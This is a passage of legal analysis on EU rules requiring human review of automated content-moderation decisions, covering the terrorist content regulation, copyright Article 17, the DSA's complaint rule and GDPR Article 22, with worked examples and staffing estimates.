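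The companies that spoke to FRA differed on whether they could check a post before removing it. One always removes first and reviews afterwards. Some large companies try to assess the content first, but usually have to remove it before the authority has answered their questions. Authorities sometimes send orders in batches, and the company then has one hour to deal with all of them. A large platform with reviewers on duty at night could have someone watch a two-minute video in that time. At a smaller company, the only person who handles terrorist content may have other duties and may be off duty when an order arrives at night.

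A reviewer who concludes in time that the authority is wrong must still take the post down and contest the order later. In Baum and Laux's terms, this person is neither a gate nor a switch, because the removal goes ahead whatever they think. FRA suggests letting a provider with a duly justified concern challenge an order before carrying it out.

The argument against such a change is that some footage does harm within minutes. Interviewees from every group accepted the need for speed with videos like that of the livestreamed 2019 Christchurch attack. Several doubted that other terrorist content is equally urgent. Some of the authorities' own officials told FRA that they would accept a delay of up to 24 hours, which supports that doubt. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down a national law with a similar one-hour rule as a disproportionate limit on free speech. The Commission was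 due to evaluate the EU regulation by June 2024, and in February 2026 it announced that it would conclude the evaluation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026).

### A news report that shows a terrorist video

Suppose a small news site posts a two-minute report about an attack, including fifteen seconds of the terrorist group's own video. Under Article 1(3), material published for journalistic purposes is not terrorist content, and "an assessment" must determine the true purpose. The article does not specify who makes this assessment, but whoever does must watch the whole report, understand the commentary and find out whether the site is a real news outlet. That last task can be hard. Officials told FRA that some outlets belong to terrorist organisations, and other interviewees described propagandists who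 pass their material off as journalism.

If the platform's hash-matching tool recognises the extract, the news report may be removed without human review. FRA reports that platforms automatically take down content that matches known terrorist material, including altered versions. If a classifier flags the news report instead, it will usually go to a frontline moderator, often an outsourced one. Interviewees said moderators have 10 to 20 seconds, which is too short to watch the whole report. Some moderators also have a quota for how many cases they may pass to specialists. One interviewee said that during high-risk events, such as public protests, everything the tools flag is removed first, and human review can take up to 24 hours. On the stricter reading of Article 5(3), an exposed provider that treated the news report in any of these ways would be in breach, because the safeguard is supposed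 to protect lawful journalism.

Whoever posted the removed content can complain under Article 10 of the terrorist-content regulation. An exposed provider must examine every complaint, restore the post if the removal was unjustified and report the outcome within two weeks, but no provision requires a person to examine the complaint. FRA heard that at some companies the moderator who removed a post also decides the appeal, and that at others the tool that removed it does. Some companies automatically close an appeal if nobody reviews it within a set time, such as 48 hours, which seems incompatible with a duty to examine all complaints.

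The site would have different remedies against a removal order for the same report. It could challenge the order in court. If the order came from a country other than the provider's own, the site would also have 48 hours to request scrutiny by the authority in the provider's country, which must decide within 72 hours. A finding of a serious or manifest breach cancels the order. This means a different authority reviews the order, but three days is a long delay for news. The issuing authority can also forbid the platform to tell the site anything for six weeks, and can extend the ban by another six. FRA found that nobody had challenged a removal order in court by the time of its research.

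### Human review in the Copyright Directive

Article 17 of the Copyright Directive covers platforms that host large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by their users. Such a platform is liable for an infringing upload unless, among other things, it has made "best efforts" to obtain a licence and to keep out works that the rights holders have identified. In practice, large platforms meet the second condition with software that matches uploads against a database of films and songs. Under Article 17(7), these efforts must not block lawful uploads, and users throughout the EU may rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche.

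Article 17(9) of the copyright directive, which obliges platforms to offer a complaints procedure, also requires human review. Rights holders must justify their requests for removal, platforms must process complaints "without undue delay", and decisions to disable access to an upload or remove it "shall be subject to human review". The review requirement probably applies only after an uploader complains, although its wording alone could cover every automated block. It is in the same sentence as the rule on processing complaints, and having a person review every block would largely defeat the purpose of the software. A person may therefore never see a blocked video unless the uploader complains.

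Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?*, notes the same tendency in the DSA and related rules, which make users partly responsible by requiring them to ask for human review of automated decisions. A film studio has staff to send notices, but someone who made a joke video may not know that there is a complaints procedure, or may not think the video worth the trouble. The European legislators also did not specify what the reviewer must know or whether the reviewer must be independent of whoever set up the block. It is clearer that software alone cannot decide a complaint, which Article 10 of the terrorist-content regulation does not guarantee.

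### What the Court and the Commission added

Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the parts of Article 17 that led platforms to use filters. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (Case C-401/19), decided in April 2022, the Court accepted that large platforms have to check uploads in advance and that only automatic tools can do this at the necessary scale. It held that this limits freedom of expression. Vargas Penagos points out in *The digital prior restraint* that the Court therefore required "a particularly tight legal framework" for such filters. The Court still upheld Article 17 because it found enough safeguards in the text.

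The most important of these safeguards apply before a platform blocks an upload. A filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads is incompatible with freedom of expression. The law also cannot require a platform to block an upload if the platform would have to make its own independent assessment to find it unlawful, such as deciding whether an exception applies. The Court treated complaints and human review as additional protection when a platform still wrongly blocks an upload. A platform therefore cannot justify an inadequate filter by having people review complaints. The Court did not explain what those reviewers must do or know.

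The Commission had issued guidance on Article 17 in June 2021, while the case was pending. The guidance is not binding, but it is more specific than the directive or the judgment about when human review should take place. It says platforms should in principle limit automatic blocking to "manifestly infringing" uploads, such as an exact copy of a whole film. Other uploads should go online, and if the rights holder objects, a person should review them while they remain available. The Commission made an exception for works, such as unreleased films, that rights holders "earmark" because unauthorised copies could cause them significant economic harm. It suggested that platforms might carry out a rapid human review of uploads containing such works before publication.

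The exception fits poorly with the later judgment. If a reviewer has to consider whether a clip is a parody before it can appear, the platform is making the kind of independent assessment that the Court said the law could not require as a condition of blocking. A platform may still choose to do this, and a quick human review is better for the uploader than an automatic block. But the clip stays offline until the reviewer has checked it, and rights holders have an incentive to earmark content broadly.

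### A parody of a film scene

A user might dub new dialogue over forty seconds of a well-known film to mock a politician. Software can detect the copied footage and measure its length, but that does not settle whether the clip is lawful. In *Deckmyn* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. To judge this, the reviewer has to know the original scene, understand the new dialogue and recognise the politician. Legal training would help with borderline cases, but for most clips the ability to recognise humour in the relevant language is probably more useful.

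Under the judgment, the platform should not block this clip automatically, and under the guidance it should publish the clip and wait for an objection. If the film is earmarked, somebody might review the clip before it is published. If the platform blocks it anyway, the user must complain, the studio must justify its request, and a person must decide. To decide properly, that person needs to see the whole clip and the user's explanation. If they saw only the forty matching seconds, perhaps without the new sound, they would miss what makes the clip lawful. Keller and Bridy's point that staff cannot know what a rights holder has licensed matters less than usual here, because a parody within the exception needs no licence.

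If another broadcaster owned part of the footage, one filter might stop the news report as suspected terrorist content and another as a suspected copyright infringement. Under the terrorist-content law, an exposed platform should have human verification around the tool but could let software handle the complaint. Under copyright law, the platform could let software make the initial match but would need a person to handle the complaint. It is hard to think of a principled reason for this difference, because the reviewer has much the same task in both cases, which is to work out why somebody used another person's footage.

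### Reasons and a right of reply for the media

The European Media Freedom Act, adopted in 2024, tries to protect journalism differently. Under Article 18, media services can send a very large online platform (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) a declaration stating, among other things, that they are editorially independent and subject to recognised standards. If the platform accepts the declaration and later wants to suspend the service or restrict its content for breaching the platform's terms, it must first send its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. This lets the outlet, which probably knows the context better than any moderator, explain it before the platform removes the post.

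Article 18 does not require a person at the platform to read the reply, so the platform could in theory let software weigh the media service's arguments. In practice a sensible platform would use a person, because a dispute with a newspaper attracts attention. The general appeal rule in the DSA applies to later complaints. Article 18 does mention human review in the declaration, where the media service must state that it does not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

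The right of reply does not apply when a platform is meeting its obligations on illegal content under EU law, or certain DSA duties to protect minors and reduce systemic risks. A news site whose report is the subject of a terrorist-content order therefore does not get 24 hours to reply. It normally would if the platform removed the same report only because the platform's own terms forbid graphic violence, provided the platform had accepted the site's declaration. An eyewitness who posted the footage would not qualify for the right of reply.

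### Human confirmation of child sexual abuse material

The most precise rule on human involvement is in a temporary law on private messages. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 created an exemption from EU privacy rules so that messaging and email services could voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material. Its conditions included human oversight of the scanning and, where necessary, human intervention. Providers also could not report previously unidentified material or suspected grooming to law enforcement without "prior human confirmation". This specifies which decision requires a person, for what content and when. The reviewer may, for example, prevent a family's holiday photographs from being reported to the police. The confirmation requirement does not cover known images. Nor does it specify the reviewer's qualifications or stop a service from suspending an account before anyone has looked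 at the material.

That exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. The Commission had proposed extending it by two years, but Parliament voted 311 to 228 against this in March, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). On 9 July, Parliament backed amendments for a narrower exemption, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Two weeks later, the Council gave final approval to a new interim regulation, which CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) describes as reinstating the lapsed framework. The regulation runs until 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). If the 2021 conditions returned unchanged, providers must again have a person confirm new material and suspected grooming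 before reporting either.

The permanent law is still under negotiation. Breyer (2026) reported in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* that talks between the EU institutions on 29 September ended without a deal to make mass scanning of private messages permanently legal. Breyer, a former member of Parliament, campaigns against such scanning and welcomed the result. Until the institutions agree, no permanent EU law will contain the requirement of prior human confirmation.

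## "Appropriately qualified staff": the appeal rule in the Digital Services Act

The laws on terrorist content, copyright and child sexual abuse material each deal with one kind of content. The DSA covers illegal content in general, as well as lawful posts that break a platform's own rules. It requires human involvement in moderation decisions only at the appeal stage. Under Article 20(6), "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise platforms' decisions on users' complaints, and platforms may not leave these decisions "solely" to automated tools. Lawyers disagree about whether this requires a person to look at every complaint.

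### Automated first decisions

A platform may let software make the first decision alone. The DSA's 24 defined terms, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), include content moderation, which covers activities "whether automated or not". They do not include human review or qualified staff. Recital 54, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of *Chapter III*, mentions providers that restrict content "exclusively by automated means". The only expectation it sets for them is that they tell the user what they did, why, and how to contest it.

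Four articles set out what platforms must disclose about automation:

- Under Article 14, a platform's terms must describe its moderation tools and procedures, including "algorithmic decision-making and human review".
- Under Article 15, it must publish a report at least once a year with indicators of its automated tools' accuracy, their possible error rate and any safeguards. The report also covers the training and help that moderators receive.
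- Under Article 16, a platform that uses software to handle a notice of illegal content must tell the person who sent it.
- Under Article 17, it must give the uploader a statement of reasons, which says whether software found the post or helped to make the decision, and which law or house rule the post broke.

None of these articles requires a person to take part. Enarsson points out that Article 15 requires platforms to report on moderators' training but not to provide any. She also quotes an entry from the Commission's public database of moderation decisions, in which TikTok declares that it used automated measures both to detect a case of hate speech and to decide on it. The DSA allowed this, provided TikTok disclosed it.

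### How a complaint proceeds

Suppose that a drag performer in Lisbon greets a friend online with a mock insult, and a classifier removes the post as hate speech. This is a realistic mistake, since research that Enarsson cites found that automated systems misread phrases common among drag queens. The complaint would go through these steps:

1. The platform sends the performer its statement of reasons. The performer then has at least six months to complain.
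2. The performer complains electronically and free of charge. Under recital 58, the platform may not insist on legal arguments or references to particular laws.
3. The platform must handle the complaint in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". If the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think that the post is neither illegal nor against the platform's terms, the platform must restore it without undue delay.
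4. The platform sends the performer a reasoned decision and explains what other remedies exist. Article 20(6) governs how the platform reaches this decision.
5. A performer who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, which normally has 90 days to decide and cannot bind the platform. The performer can also go to court at any stage.

The same procedure covers suspended accounts, reduced visibility and lost advertising income. People who report posts can also use it, so someone offended by the greeting could complain if the platform left it up. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

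### When the words entered the law

The Commission's December 2020 proposal contained only the second half of the rule. Its Article 17(5) required platforms to ensure that decisions on complaints "are not solely taken on the basis of automated means". The accompanying recital called for "swift and fair outcomes" and did not mention human review.

The Council of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2021) records the Commission's answers in March 2021 to 62 questions from member states about this part of the proposal. Austria and Denmark asked what people who report illegal content could do if they disagreed with the platform's decision. No government asked what part a person had to play in deciding a complaint, and the Commission did not explain it.

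In its negotiating position that November, the Council of the European Union (2021) opened the complaint procedure to people who report content. It left the sentence on automation essentially as the Commission had written it, still with no reference to staff. The European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* (2022) contains the amendments Parliament adopted on 20 January 2022. Negotiators reached an informal agreement on 23 April, according to European Sources Online, and Parliament approved the result on 5 July. The Council of the European Union (2022) noted after that vote that the act would be adopted in Parliament's wording. The reference to qualified staff therefore entered the text between late November 2021 and July 2022.

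Neither the Commission's answers nor the final Recital 58 explains what the staff should be qualified in. The recital does now mention people. It calls for complaint-handling systems that lead to "swift, non-discriminatory, non-arbitrary and fair outcomes" and, separately, "are subject to human review where automated means are used". EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the act as in force, with a March 2026 correction that does not concern the English version.

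The drafting history helps somewhat in interpreting the article. The legislators kept the Commission's condition about automation and added a second one about supervision. If they had wanted supervision alone to be enough, they could have deleted the first condition.

### Does a person have to take part in every decision?

The argument that a person does have to take part runs as follows:

1. Article 20(6) applies to "the decisions, referred to in paragraph 5".
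2. Paragraph 5 concerns the reasoned decision that a platform sends to a complainant about a particular piece of content. Each complaint leads to one such decision.
3. A platform may not take any of these decisions solely by automated means.
4. If no person took part in a decision, the platform took it solely by automated means.
5. A person must therefore take part in every decision on a complaint.

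Enarsson reads the act broadly this way, writing that it requires human review once a user contests a moderation decision. The fourth step is the weak point, because someone could object that a decision is not "solely" automated if people designed, monitored and corrected the system that produced it.

The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman take that view in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024). Their argument has both a textual and a practical part:

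1. Article 20(6) requires "supervision", which can mean overseeing a process without examining each case.
2. In recital 58, the words "are subject to human review" refer to "systems", not to complaints.
3. The most relevant reasons for human involvement here are to make moderation more accurate and to give users decisions that they can understand.
4. Reviewing every complaint serves these aims badly. There are too many complaints, and overworked moderators tend to defer to the software (automation bias).
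5. A smaller group of well-trained experts would achieve more by studying representative samples of decisions and using what they find to improve the software.
6. Since the text allows this kind of supervision, platforms and regulators should interpret the article accordingly.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the first reading makes the reviewer a gate, while Griffin and Stallman would put the expert on the loop.

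### Objections to supervising only the system

The textual part of this argument is the weaker one. If supervising the system were enough to stop its decisions being "solely" automated, any platform that met the first condition would also meet the second, making the second redundant. Lawyers normally read a provision so that each part has some effect. The drafting history also suggests that supervision is not enough. In the 2020 draft, the condition about automation was the only one, and it referred to decisions without mentioning supervision.

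The recital is not enough to support the argument. Griffin and Stallman are right about its grammar, at least in English, but a recital can only help to interpret an article, not override it. Relying on grammar alone is also odd here, because "human review" ordinarily means that a person re-examines a decision, while systems are usually said to be overseen or audited. A complaint-handling system "subject to human review" could simply be one in which people review the complaints.

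Under this reading, software could reject the Lisbon performer's complaint, and no person would see it unless it was included in a sample. The performer would still receive reasons. Article 12 also requires platforms to offer users a way to get in touch that does not rely solely on automated tools, but the person who answers may have no power to restore the post.

Griffin and Stallman do not think most users lose much by this. They doubt that it serves anyone's dignity to let every user demand a quick glance from a poorly paid worker on the other side of the world. They make an exception for people who lose their whole account, who they think should generally be able to appeal to a human representative and have a real exchange. It is sensible to concentrate effort there, but Article 20(6) applies in the same words to a deleted comment and a closed account, so it is hard to see how it could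 require a person for one and not for the other.

The performer could also go to an out-of-court body, which users may do without complaining to the platform first. Jahangir, in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, reports that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, had overturned the platform's original decision in over three-quarters of the 1,500 disputes it had ruled on. This does not show that platforms get three-quarters of complaints wrong, because people who pursue a dispute this far probably have better cases than average, and the total includes disputes in which the platform never supplied the content. The figure does suggest that outside review is valuable to those who use it, though most people with a deleted comment will not.

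Complainants also cannot count on a regulator to correct the decision in their own case. In its 2021 answers, recorded by the Council of the European Union, the Commission explained that public enforcement of the DSA should serve the general interest in proper oversight, rather than enforce individuals' rights in specific cases. It added that users may be able to rely directly on provisions that give them individual rights, and the complaint procedure appears to be one of these. The DSA already regulates platforms' systems elsewhere, for instance by requiring very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. If Article 20(6) also applied only to systems, users would lose much of the one procedure inside the platform that deals with their own case.

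### Objections to a person in every decision

The first reading leaves room for what Wagner calls quasi-automation. If a moderator takes five seconds to confirm the software's recommendation, the platform can still say that it did not decide solely by automated means. Article 20(4) requires platforms to be "diligent", which a five-second review arguably is not, but it sets no minimum time and does not require that the moderator see the whole post or be able to overrule the software.

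Article 20(6) also seems to require people in two roles, but it sets qualifications only for those who supervise. The person whose participation stops the decision from being solely automated might be somebody else, who needs no particular qualifications. A platform could have contractors with a week's training handle the complaints under a well-qualified manager who rarely sees one. The manager's qualifications would then do little to help the Lisbon performer, unless the manager trained the contractors well and took over the difficult cases. No rule requires the person who hears the complaint to be different from the one who made the first decision.

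Griffin and Stallman also argue that, if the legislators wanted a huge workforce to correct automated decisions, it is remarkable that they wrote almost nothing about its pay, conditions or training. This is a good criticism of the DSA but weaker evidence of what Article 20(6) means, because legislators often create a duty without regulating the jobs of those who carry it out.

Some complaints also seem not to need a person. The software may detect its mistake from the complaint, and waiting for somebody to approve the correction only keeps a lawful post offline. But the rule's wording does not distinguish between accepting and rejecting complaints, so it gives no basis for requiring a person only for rejections. Accepting one user's complaint can harm another user. If the software restores a post that threatens someone, for example, the person who reported it has good reason to want a human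 decision.

A more promising way to save reviewers' time is to let a person decide once for many identical complaints. If a faulty hash leads software to remove the same news clip from 10,000 accounts, a reviewer could watch the clip, find the mistake and have the software restore all the copies. Each decision would then depend on a human judgement about the content. This would not work for posts whose meaning depends on the account, such as the Syrian war footage.

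On balance, the first reading fits the article better, while Griffin and Stallman better explain how to reduce errors across a whole platform. A platform can do both by involving people in each complaint and having experts study samples of the results. The Court of Justice has not settled the legal question. Enarsson wrote in 2025 that case law was limited and that the Court had not given clear guidance on the DSA. The nearest wording in EU law is the GDPR's rule on decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a court would probably look at how judges have interpreted "solely" there.

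### How many reviewers each reading needs

Much of the case against human review of every complaint depends on the number of moderation decisions. Griffin and Stallman cite figures from YouTube, which removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. They also quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who argues that even the fraction of decisions that users appeal would overload any workforce of practical size.

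A rough calculation shows when this is true. If users contest one removal in a hundred, they file 90,000 complaints about videos and 11.6 million about comments. If each reviewer spends six hours a day on complaints for 60 working days, that makes 360 hours in the quarter. The number of reviewers needed is the number of complaints times the hours each one takes, divided by 360.

For the second reading, suppose experts want to estimate the share of all complaint decisions that are wrong to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. The standard formula for the sample size is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the true share and d is the margin of error. With d = 0.01 and p = 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample, the experts need 9,604 decisions.

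| Set-up | Decisions examined in three months | Time for each | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person takes part in every complaint about a video | 90,000 | 10 minutes | 42 |
| A person takes part in every complaint about a video or comment | 11.69 million | 10 minutes for a video, 2 for a comment | 1,116 |
| The same complaints, with only a glance at each | 11.69 million | 15 seconds | 135 |
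| Experts check one sample of all complaints | 9,604 | 20 minutes | 9 |
| Experts check a separate sample in each of the EU's 24 official languages | 230,496 | 20 minutes | 213 |

The removal figures are real, but the share of removals that users contest, the times and the working hours are invented. The YouTube figures seem to be worldwide, while the DSA protects users in the EU, so the true numbers for Article 20 should be lower. Platforms have to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, so a regulator could repeat the calculation with real data.

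Comments account for nearly all the work. Forty-two people could give every contested video ten minutes, which is hard to call impractical for a company of YouTube's size, but the objection about volume is much stronger for comments. If users contested one removal in ten instead of one in a hundred, the number of reviewers needed would rise from 1,116 to about 11,200, approaching the 15,000 moderators that Griffin and Stallman say Facebook has worldwide. But many of the deleted comments may be spam. Spammers have less reason to complain, and platforms often do not have to give them reasons for a removal.

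The third row shows that a platform could meet the first reading with almost nine-tenths fewer staff by cutting each review to 15 seconds, and still have a person in every decision. The last row shows that supervising the system can require far more experts if complaints are sampled in each language. A single sample of all complaints might show an acceptable overall error rate even if the software regularly misread Slovak or Greek.

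Reviewers would also correct different errors under the two readings. Suppose the software alone would get 5 per cent of complaints wrong, or about 584,500 in the quarter. Experts who checked a single sample would find about 480 of these mistakes, and the other 584,000 complainants would not benefit unless the platform reopened their cases. If reviewers looked at every complaint but caught only one mistake in ten, they would still correct about 58,000. But if the experts' findings helped reduce the software's error rate from 5 to 4 per cent, they would prevent about 117,000 mistakes in each following quarter.

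Griffin and Stallman could well be right that a few experts do more good than many hurried reviewers. That depends on how many errors the reviewers catch, how many correct decisions they reverse, and how much the software improves. Even if they are right, most of the benefit goes to future users, but under Article 20 the right to complain belongs to the person whose post the platform has already removed.

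### What the staff should be qualified in

A reviewer could need several kinds of knowledge to decide the Lisbon performer's complaint, starting with Portuguese and its slang. Machine translation might turn an affectionate insult into a plain one. Article 20 does not require anyone involved to be able to read the language of the post, although very large platforms must publish their terms in the official languages of all the member states where they operate.

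The reviewer also has to know the platform's own rules, such as whether its ban on hate speech exempts people who use a slur about themselves. Most platforms would probably define a qualified moderator as someone who knows these rules, and this kind of knowledge is the easiest to teach and test.

Under Article 20(4), a platform must restore a post when there are sufficient grounds to consider it both lawful and compatible with the platform's terms, so somebody may have to consider the law as well as the terms. This doesn't require every reviewer to be a lawyer. Enarsson describes how TikTok first checks posts reported as illegal against its own guidelines, then has a moderator or legal specialist check those that pass against local law. A platform could handle complaints similarly, sending only the legally difficult ones to a lawyer.

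Legal training would not help a reviewer much with the performer's greeting, because recognizing it as harmless requires knowing how drag queens talk to each other. Such knowledge can also count against a post. Enarsson notes that extremists use the number 88 as a code for "Heil Hitler", but it may also be someone's year of birth. A reviewer needs to know both uses to avoid missing the code or seeing it where it isn't. Recital 87 mentions moderators' training and "local expertise" among the things very large platforms could adapt to reduce risks. Enarsson takes this as recognition that such knowledge matters, but the recital presents it as one possible measure, not a condition for deciding complaints.

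Griffin and Stallman's reading requires a different kind of expert. If staff are there to improve the system, they must understand why the software flagged a post and be able to turn their corrections into instructions it can use. A moderator may recognise a joke immediately but have no idea how to do this, while an engineer may have the opposite problem. Who counts as qualified therefore depends partly on which reading of Article 20(6) is correct.

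The word "appropriately" suggests that the legislators wanted the qualifications to vary with the task. That is sensible, because no single degree or training course would prepare someone to judge a copyright dispute, an insult in Slovak and a suspected terrorist video. But it also makes the rule hard to enforce. A user who loses a complaint cannot easily find out who handled it, let alone show that this person lacked the right knowledge.

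The DSA is stricter about the out-of-court bodies. Each must show a national regulator that it is independent, that its members' pay does not depend on the outcome, and that it has the necessary expertise. The regulator then certifies it for particular subjects and languages. The Commission told the Council of the European Union in 2021 that it expected applicants to provide evidence such as their decision-makers' qualifications and experience. No regulator certifies the staff who decide complaints inside a platform, even though their decisions take effect directly and an out-of-court body's decisions do not bind the platform.

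For very large platforms, Article 42 only partly makes up for this. Their transparency reports must state how many people work on moderation in each official EU language, including on complaints, and describe those people's qualifications, language skills, training and support. Article 42 sets no minimum for any of these, so a platform that truthfully reported having nobody who reads Maltese would comply with it. The disclosure could still help a regulator argue that the platform breaches Article 20(6) whenever it decides a complaint about a post in Maltese. Smaller platforms do not have to publish this breakdown, so a regulator would first have to ask them who their reviewers are.

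## When a decision counts as "solely automated"

The DSA's appeal rule forbids platforms from deciding complaints "solely" by automated means, but the act does not define the word. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions "based solely on automated processing" since 2018, so regulators and courts have had time to interpret the phrase. The article applies in many fields, including lending, employment and online platforms. It can therefore cover a platform's first decision to remove a post, for which the DSA requires no human involvement.

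### Conditions and exceptions

Article 22 applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- An organisation takes a decision about an individual.
- It bases the decision solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly affects" them.

The Court of Justice has held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, even though it is worded as a "right not to be subject" to them, which sounds as though people must object first. A company can therefore breach the article even if nobody complains.

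There are three exceptions. A company may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, recital 71 says that the safeguards should "in any case" include human intervention. Under Article 22(4), software may decide alone on the basis of sensitive data, such as a person's religion or sexual orientation, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

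So a person who takes part before a decision is made can keep it outside Article 22, while a person who reviews it afterwards is a safeguard for a decision that Article 22 already covers. This gives companies a reason to put somebody nominally in charge of each decision, as Wagner warned. Article 22 also protects only individuals, so a journalist whose account a platform closes could rely on it but a newspaper company could not.

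### Authority and competence to change the decision

In February 2018, national data protection authorities adopted guidance that addresses nominal human involvement, acting as the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), issued for public consultation, quotes the main passage. Under the 2018 guidance, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be meaningful and come from "someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

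This is more demanding than the Commission's 2017 Communication, which did not give its "human experts" the power to overrule the software. A moderator who can only click "confirm" has no authority to change the decision. One who can restore a post but gets a warning for disagreeing with the software too often has mainly formal authority. A moderator who reads no Portuguese may have full authority to change the decision on the Lisbon performer's greeting but lack the competence to recognise it as a joke. The guidance does not specify how much competence is enough.

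The guidance is not legally binding, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that employees in its risk team had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic, partly because it did not explain what the employees were qualified to judge. In the Ola case, the court also applied Article 22 to profiling, including a score for how likely a driver was to commit fraud.

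The Uber ruling matters to platforms because it required the company to prove that humans were meaningfully involved in its decisions. A platform in Uber's position would need records of what its reviewers saw, how long they had and how often they disagreed with the software. A job description giving reviewers the final say would probably not persuade the court.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading authority from the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) is *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) in Case C-634/21, known as *SCHUFA* after a German credit agency. SCHUFA gives banks scores that estimate how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving a poor score. OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied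 information, while the bank made the decision.

The Court gave "decision" a broad meaning and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant the loan. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that Article 22 did not apply to it because calculating a score is not a decision. The German court in OQ's case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that much depends on this finding, since a score that banks treated as one consideration among many might not be a decision.

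The Court also argued that a narrower reading of "decision" would leave a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand this information from SCHUFA, and the bank might not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

Even if a bank employee with full authority to grant the loan had signed OQ's refusal, the score would still have been a solely automated decision. The 2018 guidance requires that the person be able to change the result, whereas *SCHUFA* concerns how much weight the machine's output has in that person's decision, and someone who is free to ignore a score may still follow it every time.

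### A flag that the reviewer almost always confirms

The EDPB applied this test to content moderation in its 2025 draft. The removal of a post would count as solely automated if no human is involved, if the human involvement is not meaningful, or if a human makes the decision but "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation.

This goes further than *SCHUFA*, which concerned two organisations, one that produced the score and one that used it. A platform often both flags content and removes it, so the user can ask a single company to explain both steps, and the gap in protection that worried the Court is much smaller. The Court might therefore decide that the 2018 test is enough inside a single company. But the Court's main reason was that the score in practice determined the outcome, and this applies equally when a moderator follows every flag.

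A high confirmation rate does not prove that this is happening. Let *a* be the share of flags that are correct, *c* the share of correct flags that a reviewer confirms, and *w* the share of wrong flags that the same reviewer confirms. The overall confirmation rate is then

*a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*.

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 flags, of which 950 are correct. A careful reviewer confirms all the correct flags and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so *w* is 0.2 and the confirmation rate is 96 per cent. A reviewer who confirms everything has a *w* of 1 and a confirmation rate of 100 per cent. The two confirmation rates are close, but only the careful reviewer saves any lawful posts, 40 in all.

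A bank cannot observe whether an applicant will repay a loan, so it relies heavily on the score, whereas a moderator can also look at the post itself. A reviewer who reads the post and agrees with the flag for their own reasons arguably does not draw strongly on it, even if the two agree 96 per cent of the time. To test whether a platform's reviewers judge independently, a regulator could ask the platform to add some deliberately wrong flags to the queue and count how many of them the reviewers confirm. Without such evidence, the platform would have to explain a very high agreement rate, and after the Uber ruling it could not count on a court to assume that its reviewers had judged independently.

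### Three reviewers

The table below applies these tests to three ways of using a reviewer, assuming the removals meet Article 22's significance requirement.

| What the reviewer does | Does the platform escape Article 22? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms flags in seconds | Usually not | The flag determines the result |
| Decides only low-confidence cases | For those cases only | Software alone decides the others |
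| Samples decisions afterwards | No | Each removal takes effect before anyone looks at it |

Whether a reviewer who confirms flags in seconds has real influence depends on the content. Someone who knows a terrorist group's symbols may need only three seconds to recognise one in a profile picture, and could reject the flag just as quickly if the software had mistaken a football badge for it, so that reviewer has real influence. But nobody can assess a ten-minute speech or a parody in that time, so the platform would be relying on the flag even though a person confirmed it. A platform that gives every post the same few seconds would probably avoid Article 22 only for posts that can be assessed that quickly.

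Reviewers of low-confidence cases are in the best position to decide for themselves, because software that is unsure gives them little to rely on. If they see the whole post and can decide either way, a person has made the decision. But Article 22 applies to each decision separately. If the software deletes 90,000 posts with very high scores and sends 10,000 doubtful ones to reviewers, their work doesn't make the 90,000 deletions any less automated. The platform can't avoid Article 22 by arguing that a person chose the score above which the software deletes posts, because people write the rules for all software and Article 22 would then never apply.

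Checking a sample of decisions afterwards may improve the software, but every decision in the sample was solely automated when the software made it. If a reviewer restores a post, that is a new decision by a human, and the original removal has already been in effect for hours or weeks. If the platform instead held back its deletions until someone had checked the sample, only the decisions on posts that person actually examined would no longer be solely automated.

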